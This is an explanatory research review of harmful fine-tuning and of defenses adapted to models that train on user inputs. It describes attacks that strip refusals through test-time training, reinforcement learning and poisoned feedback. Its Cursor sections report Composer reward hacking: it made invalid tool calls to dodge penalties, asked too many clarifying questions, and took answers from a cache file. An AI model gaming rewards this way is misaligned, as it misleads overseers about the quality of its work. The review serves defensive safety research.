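# Adapting defenses against harmful fine-tuning to models that train on user inputs

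## Fine-tuning services and models that learn from their users

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a safety-trained language model comply with harmful requests. It can be a deliberate attack or an accident. Researchers have studied it mostly in fine-tuning as a service, where a provider trains its model on a dataset that a customer uploads and then serves the customized model to that customer. Since 2023 they have proposed dozens of defenses for this setting.

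A model could also suffer the same damage by training on what people type, supply or rate while they use it. This data arrives unvetted, in real time and from many sources at once. Few experiments have tested the known defenses under such live updates. Claims about how well they would work in this setting are therefore often inferences from their design, and must be kept separate from measured results.

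### Safety training, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model computes its answers from billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pre-training sets these weights by having the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A model with only this training will continue almost any text, including a request for malware, so providers add safety training. The two common methods are instruction tuning, which trains on requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers that people rate highly. The model learns to refuse from the part of the training material called alignment data, which pairs harmful requests with safe answers.

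Fine-tuning is more training on a smaller dataset. Each example holds a system prompt *s* (standing instructions), a user message *u* and a target answer *a*. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the task as a search for a change Δθ to the weights θ:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log P(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

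Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the model gives a high probability to each of the *m* target answers. It does this in many small steps, each using a batch of examples, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far the weights move. The formula has no term for safety, so refusals and compliant answers count equally, and the model keeps refusing as before only if the new examples happen not to disturb that behavior.

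Changing every weight for every customer is expensive, so many services use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, which together are called an adapter. Their product is added to *W*, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with an inner dimension of 8 adjusts about 65,000. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, compares an adapter to a sticky note added to a cookbook. An adapter takes about as much memory as a short iPhone video, so a provider can keep a single base model and load a different adapter for each customer or user. Removing the adapter restores the original model. While the adapter is loaded, however, LoRA itself does not protect against harmful fine-tuning, and many of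 the experiments that destroy a model's refusals use it.

### The service and its threat model

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), divides the standard fine-tuning service into two stages. In the alignment stage, the provider gives a pre-trained model its safety training. In the user fine-tuning stage, the provider trains the aligned model on data a customer uploads and serves the result from its own machines. Providers do not usually repeat the safety training afterwards, because doing so for every customer would cost too much and could undo the customization the customer paid for.

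The attacker acts through the uploaded dataset, which contains *n* examples. A fraction *p* of them, called the harmful ratio, pair a harmful request with an answer that complies, and the rest are ordinary examples of the customer's task. If *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.1, 100 examples are harmful. The threat model also includes the benign case, *p* = 0, because harmless data can weaken refusals too.

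Customers choose only the data. The provider picks the training algorithm, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data (epochs), and it may filter or alter the upload. Most research also assumes that the provider has alignment data and, for some defenses, harmful examples that do not overlap with the attacker's. With an overlap, the defense would be prepared using examples from the attack it is tested against, so the test would be a poor measure of how well it works.

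Fine-tuning on harmful data has the same effect on a model whether or not the customer intended harm. Huang and colleagues describe a customer who poisons a dataset on purpose, perhaps to make the provider legally liable for what the model then produces on its servers. They consider it more common for a customer to have gathered the data in the course of business and not screened it, whether through inability or neglect.

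Researchers judge a defense by two numbers, harmful score and task accuracy. The harmful score is the share of a model's answers to harmful test requests that a classifier marks as harmful. Task accuracy, often called fine-tune accuracy, is the model's performance on the customer's intended task, such as the share of school mathematics problems it solves. Both matter, since a model that refuses every request has a perfect harmful score but is useless to customers. Harmful scores are hard to compare between papers because some teams use a moderation model as judge, some ask GPT-4 for a grade from 1 to 5, and some only search the answer for stock refusal phrases. Comparisons within one experiment are much more reliable.

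### How little data it takes

Most later work starts from a result by Qi and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Meta's open model Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own machines. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data and counted the answers that a GPT-4 judge gave the worst grade.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
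|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions, benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions, benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The ten-example run cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service, and on Llama-2 it took five training steps. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no toxic content, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged them. Training on these examples raised the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0% to 87.3%.

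The benign rows matter more for models that learn from use. Nobody in those runs was trying to remove refusals, yet a single pass over ordinary instruction data removed them for roughly a quarter of the test requests in GPT-3.5 Turbo. These are old models, and Huang and colleagues report that providers, including OpenAI and Google, have since added filters on uploads. The effect has persisted beyond those models, however. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran attacks and defenses under a common protocol and again found that purely benign examples can compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models.

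Fine-tuning on benign data does not always make a model more harmful. Huang and colleagues aligned a Llama-2-7B model themselves and then fine-tuned it on SST2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, with varying amounts of harmful data mixed in. The harmful score rose with the amount of harmful data but hardly moved on SST2 alone. One likely reason is that SST2 asks only for a label, whereas Alpaca consists of open-ended instructions with obliging answers. Another is the learning rate, which they had chosen partly because it kept the harmful score low. Qi and colleagues found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage from Alpaca worse. An update computed from a single conversation has a very small batch, so live training may be especially vulnerable, though their smallest batch held 16 examples and they did not test live updates.

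Task accuracy barely changed in the SST2 experiment, even at high harmful ratios, so a provider that monitored only task accuracy would not have noticed a problem. The losses (the error that training tries to reduce) changed considerably. Loss on the alignment data rose, which means the model was forgetting its safe answers. Loss on harmful examples fell, including those absent from the training set, so the model was also getting better at producing harmful answers in general. Some defenses try to stop the forgetting, while others try to stop the harmful learning.

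The number of examples matters as well as the harmful share. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) held the harmful ratio at 20% and enlarged the dataset. Task accuracy improved, but the harmful score got worse. A stream of user inputs keeps growing, so a harmful share that does little damage in one small upload might do a lot over months. This extrapolates from finite uploads, but it is the main reason to worry about cumulative erosion, the loss of safety behavior over a series of updates that may each look harmless.

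### Three kinds of update from use

A product can improve with use without any change to its model's weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* separates three mechanisms that are often all called continual learning: storing memories, revising the system's written instructions, and changing the weights. Of these, only changing the weights can overwrite safety training the way fine-tuning does. An article in Lawfare also treats "test-time training" as another name for continual learning in general. Here the term has its narrower meaning of running a few training steps on a request, or on examples supplied with it, before the model answers.

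A user-driven update is any change to a model's weights that is computed from what users type, supply or rate while using the model. These updates differ in how long they last and which users they affect.

A temporary update changes a model's weights for a single request. For example, a student pastes in five solved chemistry problems and asks for help with a sixth. The service trains the model on the five for a few steps, answers the student, and then discards the altered weights, so the update affects only that student's answer.

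With a personal update, the service keeps the change but uses it for only one user. For example, an email assistant might train a small LoRA adapter every night on the drafts its owner corrected that day, and load the adapter whenever the owner logs in. If the corrections weaken the model's refusals, only the owner has a less safe assistant, possibly without knowing it.

A shared update changes the model for everyone, including people who never supplied any data. For example, a coding assistant records which suggestions programmers keep or delete, and the developer trains the next version on those records. An attacker who corrupts a shared update changes the answers other people see, while one who corrupts a temporary or personal update gets a compliant model for private use, much like a customer of a fine-tuning service.

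### Five assumptions of the service setting

Defenses for fine-tuning services rest on conditions that the upload model supplies for free, and papers seldom list them. Five matter most.

A fine-tuning service receives the whole dataset before training starts, so the provider can scan all of it, compare examples with one another and look for outliers. The dataset has one owner, who agreed to terms of use and whose account the provider can close. Most of the data is benign, so a filter can look for examples that differ from the rest, and the model can still learn something useful after the harmful ones are removed. Training ends before the model is served, so there is one finished set of weights to repair. The provider also has time to check the result, because customers expect to wait after uploading a dataset.

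| Assumption | Temporary update | Personal update | Shared update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset is complete before training | Holds for the single request | Removed | Removed |
| The dataset has one owner | Holds | Holds | Removed |
| Mostly benign data surrounds the harmful part | Removed | Removed | Weakened: likely on average, uncertain in any one batch |
| Training ends before the model is served | Holds: the steps finish before the answer begins | Removed | Removed |
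| There is time to check the result | Removed | Weakened: depends on the schedule and the number of users | Weakened: depends on the release cycle |

These entries follow from the definitions of the updates, not from experiments, and some are debatable. A temporary update has one owner in the sense that one person sent the request, but that person may have pasted in a web page written by a stranger. A benign background was not guaranteed in the service setting either. In the harmful-example attack of Qi and colleagues, every example was harmful, so *p* was 1. Still, Nguyen and colleagues describe the typical poisoned upload as a small harmful fraction among benign examples, and their defense, like many others, assumes such a mixture. A single request does not provide that mixture, and all of it may be harmful.

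Each kind of update in the table keeps at least one of the five conditions. A temporary update has a complete dataset, one owner and a finished set of weights, but it leaves little time for a defense to run. A defense that runs in milliseconds could in principle work there unchanged. With shared updates, the developer may have hours for testing, but the data comes from many people, and no one person's share has to look suspicious.

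The form of the data also changes, which the table doesn't show. An upload contains target answers that the customer wrote or chose. Users of a deployed model often supply only a question, a thumbs-down, or the fact that they deleted a suggestion, and the developer has to turn this into a training signal, commonly through reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues note that most defenses modify supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training in the formula above, and that defenses for training on preferences remain under-explored. The attack also works with preference training, as one of the early studies in their survey showed by removing safety behavior through training on reversed preferences.

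### Where defenses act

The literature sorts defenses by when they intervene.

A provider can prepare a model during the alignment stage, before fine-tuning, so that later training does less harm. Vaccine and Booster, two of the best-known methods, work this way. The provider does this work only once, however many updates follow, which is useful if there are thousands of them. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that the protection is static and may fail against many training steps or a large learning rate. A long series of user-driven updates adds up to many training steps.

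During fine-tuning, a provider can screen the data, mix in alignment data as the Lisa method does, freeze the parameters that matter most for refusals, or penalize large departures from the weights of a reference model, a frozen copy of the safety-trained original. These measures add work for the provider at every update.

After fine-tuning, a provider can repair the finished weights, as Safe LoRA and Antidote do, or test them and withhold a model that fails. Repair requires the fewest assumptions about which data did the damage, but it needs a finished model, and the provider has to repeat it each time the weights change.

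Huang and colleagues add an earlier intervention, removing harmful text from the pre-training corpus, but a provider whose model is already trained cannot use it. The three-stage scheme is otherwise standard, and Li and colleagues use nearly the same one. In their experiments, defenses built for one stage rarely generalized to attacks from another, which is a reason not to rely on any single stage. They tested conventional fine-tuning attacks, so how the stages combine under live updates remains unmeasured.

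### What deployed systems do in late 2026

S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most deployed generative AI systems do not change their weights while answering, despite a common belief that they learn during use. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* similarly describes how a company might collect feedback, fine-tune a new version, evaluate it and only then release it. It acknowledges that outsiders can see little of how often models change.

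One exception is the company behind the code editor Cursor, which makes fully shared updates to its coding model, Composer, by training it on signals from live user interactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports new versions as often as every five hours.

Researchers designed most of the defenses for services that fine-tune a model on data the customer uploads, and OpenAI is phasing out its own. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to create one on May 7, 2026. Organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2, and the remaining active customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. For fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model in the 2023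 experiments, the page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date. The software company Tessl wrote after OpenAI's announcement that businesses could still get managed fine-tuning for Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and for Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

Fixed models and models that learn from their users differ less than these accounts suggest. A company that collects ratings, trains on them and releases a new version some months later also updates the model for all its users, only more slowly. It has time for checks, and it can assemble and inspect the whole dataset before training begins. Shortening the cycle from months to hours removes most of that time, though the data still comes from the same sources.

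## Test-time training and the loss of refusals

Test-time training usually makes temporary updates to the model, which the service discards after each answer. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) gives long documents as the clearest use. Models often fail to use information in a document even when it fits easily in their context window, and training on the document is another way for them to learn it. Other versions train on solved examples or on the model's own attempts at a hard problem. Research on the approach is growing quickly, and the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counted 87 papers on it.

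Safety training shaped the model's original weights, so refusals may not survive even a brief change to them. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) measured how often refusals survive.

### Three ways to train on a request

Antonelli and colleagues write the update as

$$\theta' = T(\theta, D; \lambda)$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the safety-trained model, *D* for the training data, and λ for settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps. The procedure *T* takes between one and ten steps in their experiments. The model answers with the new weights θ′, and the service then restores θ. *D* always includes or accompanies the user's prompt *x*, and it may include extra material from the user.

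Prompt-only training minimizes −log *P*(*x*; θ) on the request *x* alone, so the model gets better at predicting the request's words. The data contains no answers, and nothing in it rewards compliance.

In few-example training, the user supplies several questions with answers. The model trains on all of them together and then receives a new question, as in the example of the student with five solved chemistry problems.

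Target-opening training uses a prompt, *x*, and the first few words, *y*, of a desired answer. It minimizes −log *P*(*y* | *x*; θ), which makes the model more likely to begin its answer with those words. Antonelli and colleagues use it as a simple substitute for test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers that earn a reward.

In both attacks that supplied extra material, the training data contained no complete harmful answers, only short openings agreeing to help. Once the model had learned to start this way, it produced the rest of the answer using information from its earlier training.

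### Results by model and number of steps

The main test used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark, and seven open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. After each update, the model produced ten answers, and another model, Llama 3 70B, judged them. The main measure, ASR@10, is a demanding standard for a defense because it counts the share of harmful test requests for which at least one of the ten answers is harmful. With few-example training, about 75% of individual answers were harmful on average, but ASR@10 was 95%.

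Across all seven models tested with LoRA, average ASR@10 reached 95% with five harmful examples and 93% with a target opening. Prompt-only training raised it from 4% to 17%. Full fine-tuning of the five smaller models gave similar averages for the two stronger attacks, at 99% with harmful examples and 92% with a target opening.

| Model (LoRA, ASR@10) | No training | Prompt only, worst of four step counts | Five examples, 1 step | Five examples, 5 steps | Target opening, 1 step | Target opening, 5 steps |
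|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 82% | 100% | 82% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 8% | 24% | 94% | 78% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 22% | 0% | 98% | 12% | 70% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 84% | 100% | 82% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 2% | 0% | 78% | 20% | 96% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 8% | 10% | 94% | 12% | 92% |

The two largest models mostly withstood a single step but not five. Llama 3 8B also withstood one step, so size does not fully explain the resistance. More training did not always do more damage. Qwen3 32B fell from 78% to 60% between five and ten steps on five examples.

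The averages of 95%, 93% and 17% use each model's worst (highest) result across step counts of one, two, five and ten. This hardly matters for few-example training, where using five steps for every model also gives 95%. It matters a lot for prompt-only training, where using one step for every model gives 13% and using ten gives 6%, close to the 4% that the models scored without training. With only 50 requests, each one is worth two percentage points, and picking the highest of four noisy results pushes the average up.

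The effect of prompt-only training still looks real. On JailbreakBench, a separate set of 100 harmful requests, a single LoRA step raised average ASR@10 from about 5% to 20%. Nearly all of the increase came from the three smaller Qwen models, but larger models can also be affected. On 48 requests about weapons and illegal drugs, prompt-only training raised Qwen3 32B's rate from 10% to 25%, while Llama 3 70B's stayed at 2%.

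Antonelli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and adapter settings for each smaller model using the target-opening attack, then reused them for the other two kinds of training. They did not tune the 32B and 70B models separately, so some of the large models' resistance may come from poorly suited settings. A real provider would choose λ to improve ordinary answers, and none of these results measure how much safety would be lost at those values.

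### Evidence that the weight change is responsible

Harmful examples in a prompt can sometimes get a model to comply without any training, so Antonelli and colleagues ran a control in which they put the same kind of five-example set into the conversation without updating the weights. Average ASR@10 was 10.9%, and five of the seven models refused every request. After five LoRA steps on such examples, average ASR@10 was 94.9%. The difference is strong evidence that training caused the loss of refusals.

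Training on one example was often enough to make a model comply with harmful requests. After five LoRA steps on a single example, ASR@10 was 98% for Llama 3 8B and 100% for Qwen3 8B, but only 48% for Gemma 7B. The training examples also did not have to come from the same category as the test request. The researchers sorted the harmful requests into five categories, such as cybercrime and harassment, and trained four models on examples from one category at a time. Almost every pairing of training and test category gave an average ASR@10 above 85%.

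They conclude that the models became more compliant in general, because they often refused fewer harmless requests too. Qwen3 8B went from refusing 13% of harmless requests to 1% after five LoRA steps on five examples. But under the same training, Llama 3 8B went from refusing 30% of harmless requests to 58%, while answering almost all the harmful ones. A provider therefore could not rely on a drop in unnecessary refusals as a warning sign.

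### A test through a commercial interface

Antonelli and colleagues found no commercial interface dedicated to test-time training, so they used Tinker, Thinking Machines' managed service for fine-tuning open-weight models (InfoQ, *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*, 2025). They tested Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, with no tuning specific to the service.

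The attack did not succeed with fewer than five training steps. After five steps, few-example training gave an attack success rate (ASR@10) of 56% for Qwen3 8B and 86% for GPT-OSS 120B, and target-opening training gave 86% and 88%, respectively. After ten steps, GPT-OSS 120B reached 100% with few-example training and 98% with target-opening training. Prompt-only training produced no harmful answers from either model. The attack cost less than $2.

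This confirms that the weight changes work on a provider's own machines and on a larger model. It is less informative about a future test-time training product, because Tinker customers choose the data, the learning rate and the number of steps, while the standard threat model for fine-tuning services leaves the last two to the provider.

Strangely, with five examples, Qwen3 8B dropped from 56% after five steps to 2% after ten, while the target-opening attack on the same model climbed to 100%. Overfitting is a plausible cause of the drop, since the scoring counted broken answers as safe.

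### Broken answers that look harmful

A model that trains repeatedly on one prompt or a few short openings can overfit, or learn them too literally. Some models kept repeating the agreeable opening, copied the request back, or produced gibberish. Others wrote a neat list of steps with no content. These answers wouldn't help anyone do harm, but they often start with an offer to help, which the safety judge classified as compliance.

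To measure the problem, Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 broken answers and added them to 300 answers that people had already labeled. The judge marked all 50 as harmful, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. Simple rules that checked for features such as repetition and copied text caught 45 of the 50. A second language model, asked only whether each answer was a real answer, caught all 50.

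The second judge at first rejected some good answers as unfinished because the labeled benchmark cuts answers off after 150 tokens. Telling it to ignore the cutoff raised overall accuracy to 92.3%. In the attack experiments, an answer counted as a success only if one judge rated it harmful and the other rated it well formed. The reported 95% and 93% already include this correction.

Antonelli and colleagues describe the uncorrected judge as overstating attack success by up to 13 points. That figure is the judge's loss of accuracy on a benchmark where they had set the share of broken answers at one in seven. The inflation in an actual attack depends on how many answers break, which will vary with the model and the number of steps. The correction also does not check whether harmful instructions are accurate, so a fluent but useless answer can still count as a successful attack.

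### Five harmful examples against a thousand mixed ones

A poisoned upload in which 100 of 1,000 examples are harmful contains 20 times as many harmful examples as the five-example attack, but its harmful ratio *p* is 0.1, compared with 1 for the five-example set.

If *g*<sub>h</sub> is the average gradient (the direction in which training pushes the weights) for harmful examples and *g*<sub>b</sub> the average for benign ones, the gradient for the whole dataset is

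$$g = p\,g_h + (1-p)\,g_b$$

Harmful examples contribute on average a tenth of the weighting at each step when the model trains on the upload, and all of it when the model trains on the set of five, where no ordinary task competes with them. This doesn't prove that the five examples do more damage, since the upload supplies many more steps and Antonelli and colleagues did not compare the two on the same model. It does mean that a defense has no ordinary examples in the smaller set to work with.

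If all five examples in a training set are harmful, an outlier filter would not flag any of them, because harmful examples are typical of that set. If the set also included a benign example, the filter might remove that one instead. Methods that estimate normal behavior from the majority of examples also fail, because the majority is harmful. Removing every harmful example works but leaves no data to train on.

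An empty training set is much less of a problem for a temporary update than for a fine-tuning service. A customer who uploads 1,000 examples expects a customized model, so a provider that rejects the upload loses the sale. If a provider rejects the data for a temporary update, it can skip the training and answer with the original weights, which preserve the model's refusals. The user loses only the improvement, if any, that training would have brought. The way the service works therefore suggests that providers can use a stricter filter for temporary updates, provided it judges examples one at a time, though this is not a measured result.

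Some defenses don't need a benign majority. A provider can add its own alignment data to the five examples, or inspect the weights instead of the data. Antonelli and colleagues propose a detector that inspects the weights by measuring whether training has raised the probability the model assigns to harmful answers.

### Reinforcement learning at test time

The experiments above trained on text that an attacker supplied. A model can also train on answers it has produced itself. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) does this for problems whose correct answers nobody has provided. The model answers a question many times, the most common final answer ŷ becomes the presumed solution, and each answer *y* earns a reward:

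$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = \hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. This works when the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong answer, but the same rule rewards any behavior that wins the vote.

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on mathematics competition questions with five small Qwen and Llama models. They did not reset the weights between questions, so changes could build up over a run, which usually lasted 250 steps with eight prompts per step. If a service ran this on traffic from many people, they would all share the resulting updates.

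Training on mathematics questions alone barely changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, except in one case, where compliance fell sharply. The researchers then mixed in jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past refusals, so that they made up three-eighths of the data. They tested each of the five models with three sets of jailbreaks, and harmful answers became less common in 13 of the 15 cases. In one of the other two, the share of test prompts that Qwen2.5 1.5B answered harmfully rose from 82% to 94%.

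Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies whatever a model already tends to do, but their results do not quite fit that rule. Qwen2.5 0.5B gave harmful answers to 74% of the prompts in the same jailbreak set before training and to none afterwards.

The way votes were counted offers a better explanation, and the researchers themselves use it to account for the stronger effect on refusals. Their program took the last token of each answer as its vote. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while harmful answers end in many. If 16 of 64 answers are refusals with an identical ending, and the other 48 are harmful but all end differently, the refusals win with a quarter of the answers. The increase in safety may therefore depend on how this program counted votes, and a different way of comparing answers could reverse it.

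When Khattar and colleagues replaced the jailbreaks with 50 ordinary instructions, the rate of harmful answers rose instead of falling in all five models. It went from 9% to 22% in Llama 3.2 1B and from 4% to 20% in Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 1% to 3% in Llama 3 8B. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the training rewarded following instructions in general. Qi and colleagues had found the same kind of unintended increase after supervised fine-tuning on benign data.

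A deliberate attack had a larger effect. The researchers put a harmful request and a mathematics question in the same prompt, so that an answer to both could earn the reward for the mathematics. Harmful answers from Llama 3 8B rose from about 1% to 45%, and they also became considerably more common in Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B. Two other combinations of model and jailbreak set showed no lasting increase. A simple filter that withheld the reward unless the winning answer was a number had worked against plain jailbreaks in one model, but it failed against the combined prompts because they did produce a number.

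Jailbreaks also made TTRL less effective at its intended task. Llama 3.2 3B scored 31.5% on the mathematics questions after ordinary TTRL, but only 18% to 22% when jailbreaks were mixed in. A provider with an answer key would notice this drop, but TTRL is meant for cases without one, and the voting reward is a poor substitute. In a run reported in *Hi-TTRL* (2026), the voting reward rose almost to its maximum while the reward based on correct answers fell to nearly zero.

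Khattar and colleagues trained without a penalty for moving away from a reference model, so their results do not show whether this common safeguard would have preserved refusals.

### What discarding the update protects

If each request gets its own separate update, discarding the updated weights θ′ after each answer means the next request starts from the original weights θ. One person's harmful examples therefore cannot weaken another person's model, and small losses of refusals cannot accumulate across requests. This follows from the procedure and needs no experiment to confirm.

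Services often process several requests together to save time, and computing a single update on such a batch would break the separation between users. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed this with image classifiers that adapted to a whole batch. When 5% of the images in a batch were malicious, attackers could make the model misclassify a chosen image from someone else more than 92% of the time on one benchmark. The attacker knew the model's weights and could see the other images. The attack also relied mainly on batch normalization, which large language models seldom use, so the 92% figure should not be applied to them. A shared update would still let one user's input affect another user's output, and adapting to each input separately avoids this.

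Discarding an update does not protect the response to the request that caused it, because the model has already answered with the altered weights. Antonelli and colleagues got the 95% and 93% results with updates they discarded in this way, and an attacker can send the same examples again with the next request. Anyone can already fine-tune an open model, so the added risk would be larger for models that people can reach only through a provider's service.

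Test-time training may also harm the user, because some methods train on retrieved documents that a stranger may have written. If one of those documents weakened the model's refusals, the user could get an unsafe answer without trying to. Discarding the update would protect everyone except that user. None of these experiments tested such a case.

A service might also keep its updates for a whole conversation, which falls between a temporary update and a personal one. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, using a chat service that trains an adapter on each message and discards it when the conversation ends. They ran conversations that moved gradually toward a harmful request, with 11 updates before the final message, and compared them with the same user messages without training. The updates raised ASR@10 by an average of 22 percentage points across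 four models, and from 20% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B. The model never trained on the final request, so discarding the update after every message would have removed this added risk.

The damage in those conversations was mostly limited to requests from the same conversation. Feng and colleagues tested the finished adapters for Qwen3 8B on the final requests alone, without the preceding conversation. With one answer sampled per request, the model complied with 8% of requests from the adapter's own conversation and 2.1% of those from other conversations, compared with 1% without an adapter. In the experiments of Antonelli and colleagues, examples from one category of harm also led the model to comply with requests in most others. The most likely reason for the difference is that their examples included the start of a compliant answer, while the chat service trained only on users' messages.

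Once a service stops discarding its updates, it matters how far the damage would spread. Some researchers are already working on ways to keep updates. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes methods that turn reasoning a model would normally discard into lasting memories, and others that periodically transfer what a model has learned during use into its long-term weights.

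## Training one shared model on feedback from many users

Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, for all its users. Composer works as an agent that reads a programmer's files, edits code and runs commands. The programmer then keeps the work, changes it or complains, and Cursor turns those reactions into training data.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Jackson and colleagues describe a training loop at Cursor that takes about five hours. Cursor serves the current version of the model and collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it. Software on users' machines records how they respond, and the company turns the responses into rewards, which are numerical ratings of the model's behavior. Reinforcement learning then adjusts all the model's weights to make highly rated behavior more likely. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, deploys it if nothing has become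 significantly worse, and starts collecting again.

Cursor wants live data because simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor explains that the model can also sometimes detect that it is running in a simulated environment.

Cursor also keeps the cycle short so that nearly all the training data comes from the version of the model it is about to update. Older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. A company that slowed such a loop to allow longer safety tests would therefore have to train on older data.

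Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. Edits by the model stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the two smaller gains are.

None of these numbers measures safety, and two of them might improve if safety got worse. When the model refuses a request, the user has no edit to keep and may well send a dissatisfied reply. If the rewards resemble these metrics, training could favor compliance even if no user intends an attack. This is an inference from the metrics, and Cursor has not reported such an effect.

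### Two exploits of the reward

Composer learned to get higher rewards without doing better work, a problem known as reward hacking. One method involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or use the terminal. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

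In the other exploit, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it could not be penalized for code it never wrote. Some questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage asking too many, and the rate of edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

The problem with broken tool calls could also arise with safety filters. A provider might protect a live loop by dropping every conversation that a filter flags as harmful. In reinforcement learning, that would also drop any penalty for what the model did in those conversations. If the filter reads the model's answers as well as the user's messages, the model could in principle learn to trigger it when it expects a bad reward. Keeping flagged conversations and giving harmful answers a negative reward would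 remove that incentive. No experiment here tests either approach.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, since people trying to get work done will object to a model that cheats. This is convincing for broken tools and missing edits, which annoy users, but much less so for harmful compliance, because someone who asks for malware and gets it has no reason to complain.

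### Checks before release and newer accounts

Jackson and colleagues describe two kinds of checks, the tests before each release and the monitoring that caught the falling edit rate. They name only one of the tests, CursorBench, and mention no safety evaluation, though Cursor may run one without describing it.

CursorBench would not detect that a model had stopped refusing harmful requests. Its tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, and the benchmark scores correctness, code quality, efficiency and how the agent interacts with the user.

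The technical report also shows that live feedback is only part of Composer's training. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further on code, and then ran reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. This last stage included a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common way to limit how far a model drifts from a reference model. Jackson and colleagues do not mention whether the live loop uses such a penalty, which would greatly affect how fast refusals could erode.

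Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes newer training methods but doesn't discuss the live loop or safety tests. It reports further cases of reward hacking, this time on synthetic tasks. In one case, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Cursor found these cases using AI agents as monitoring tools.

Cursor announced in August 2026 that SpaceX had completed its acquisition of the company, and the product became Grok Build on November 30, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). Cursor's *Composer* page still describes the live training in the present tense, but the description is part of a summary of the original announcement, so it is weak evidence that the training is still running.

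User data also reaches models by a slower route. According to *Model Drop*, a newsletter article on the July release of Grok 4.5, the developers trained it on trillions of tokens of interactions between Cursor's users and their code. They released it without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe safety tests. For the later Grok 4.6, Cursor reports using other models to filter out problematic training examples, but "problematic" could mean broken or low-quality as easily as unsafe.

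### An attack using only prompts and votes

Composer's users supply requests and reactions, but not the answers it trains on. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker with the same limits could poison a model. The attacker chooses prompts and votes on the answers, but the model writes every answer.

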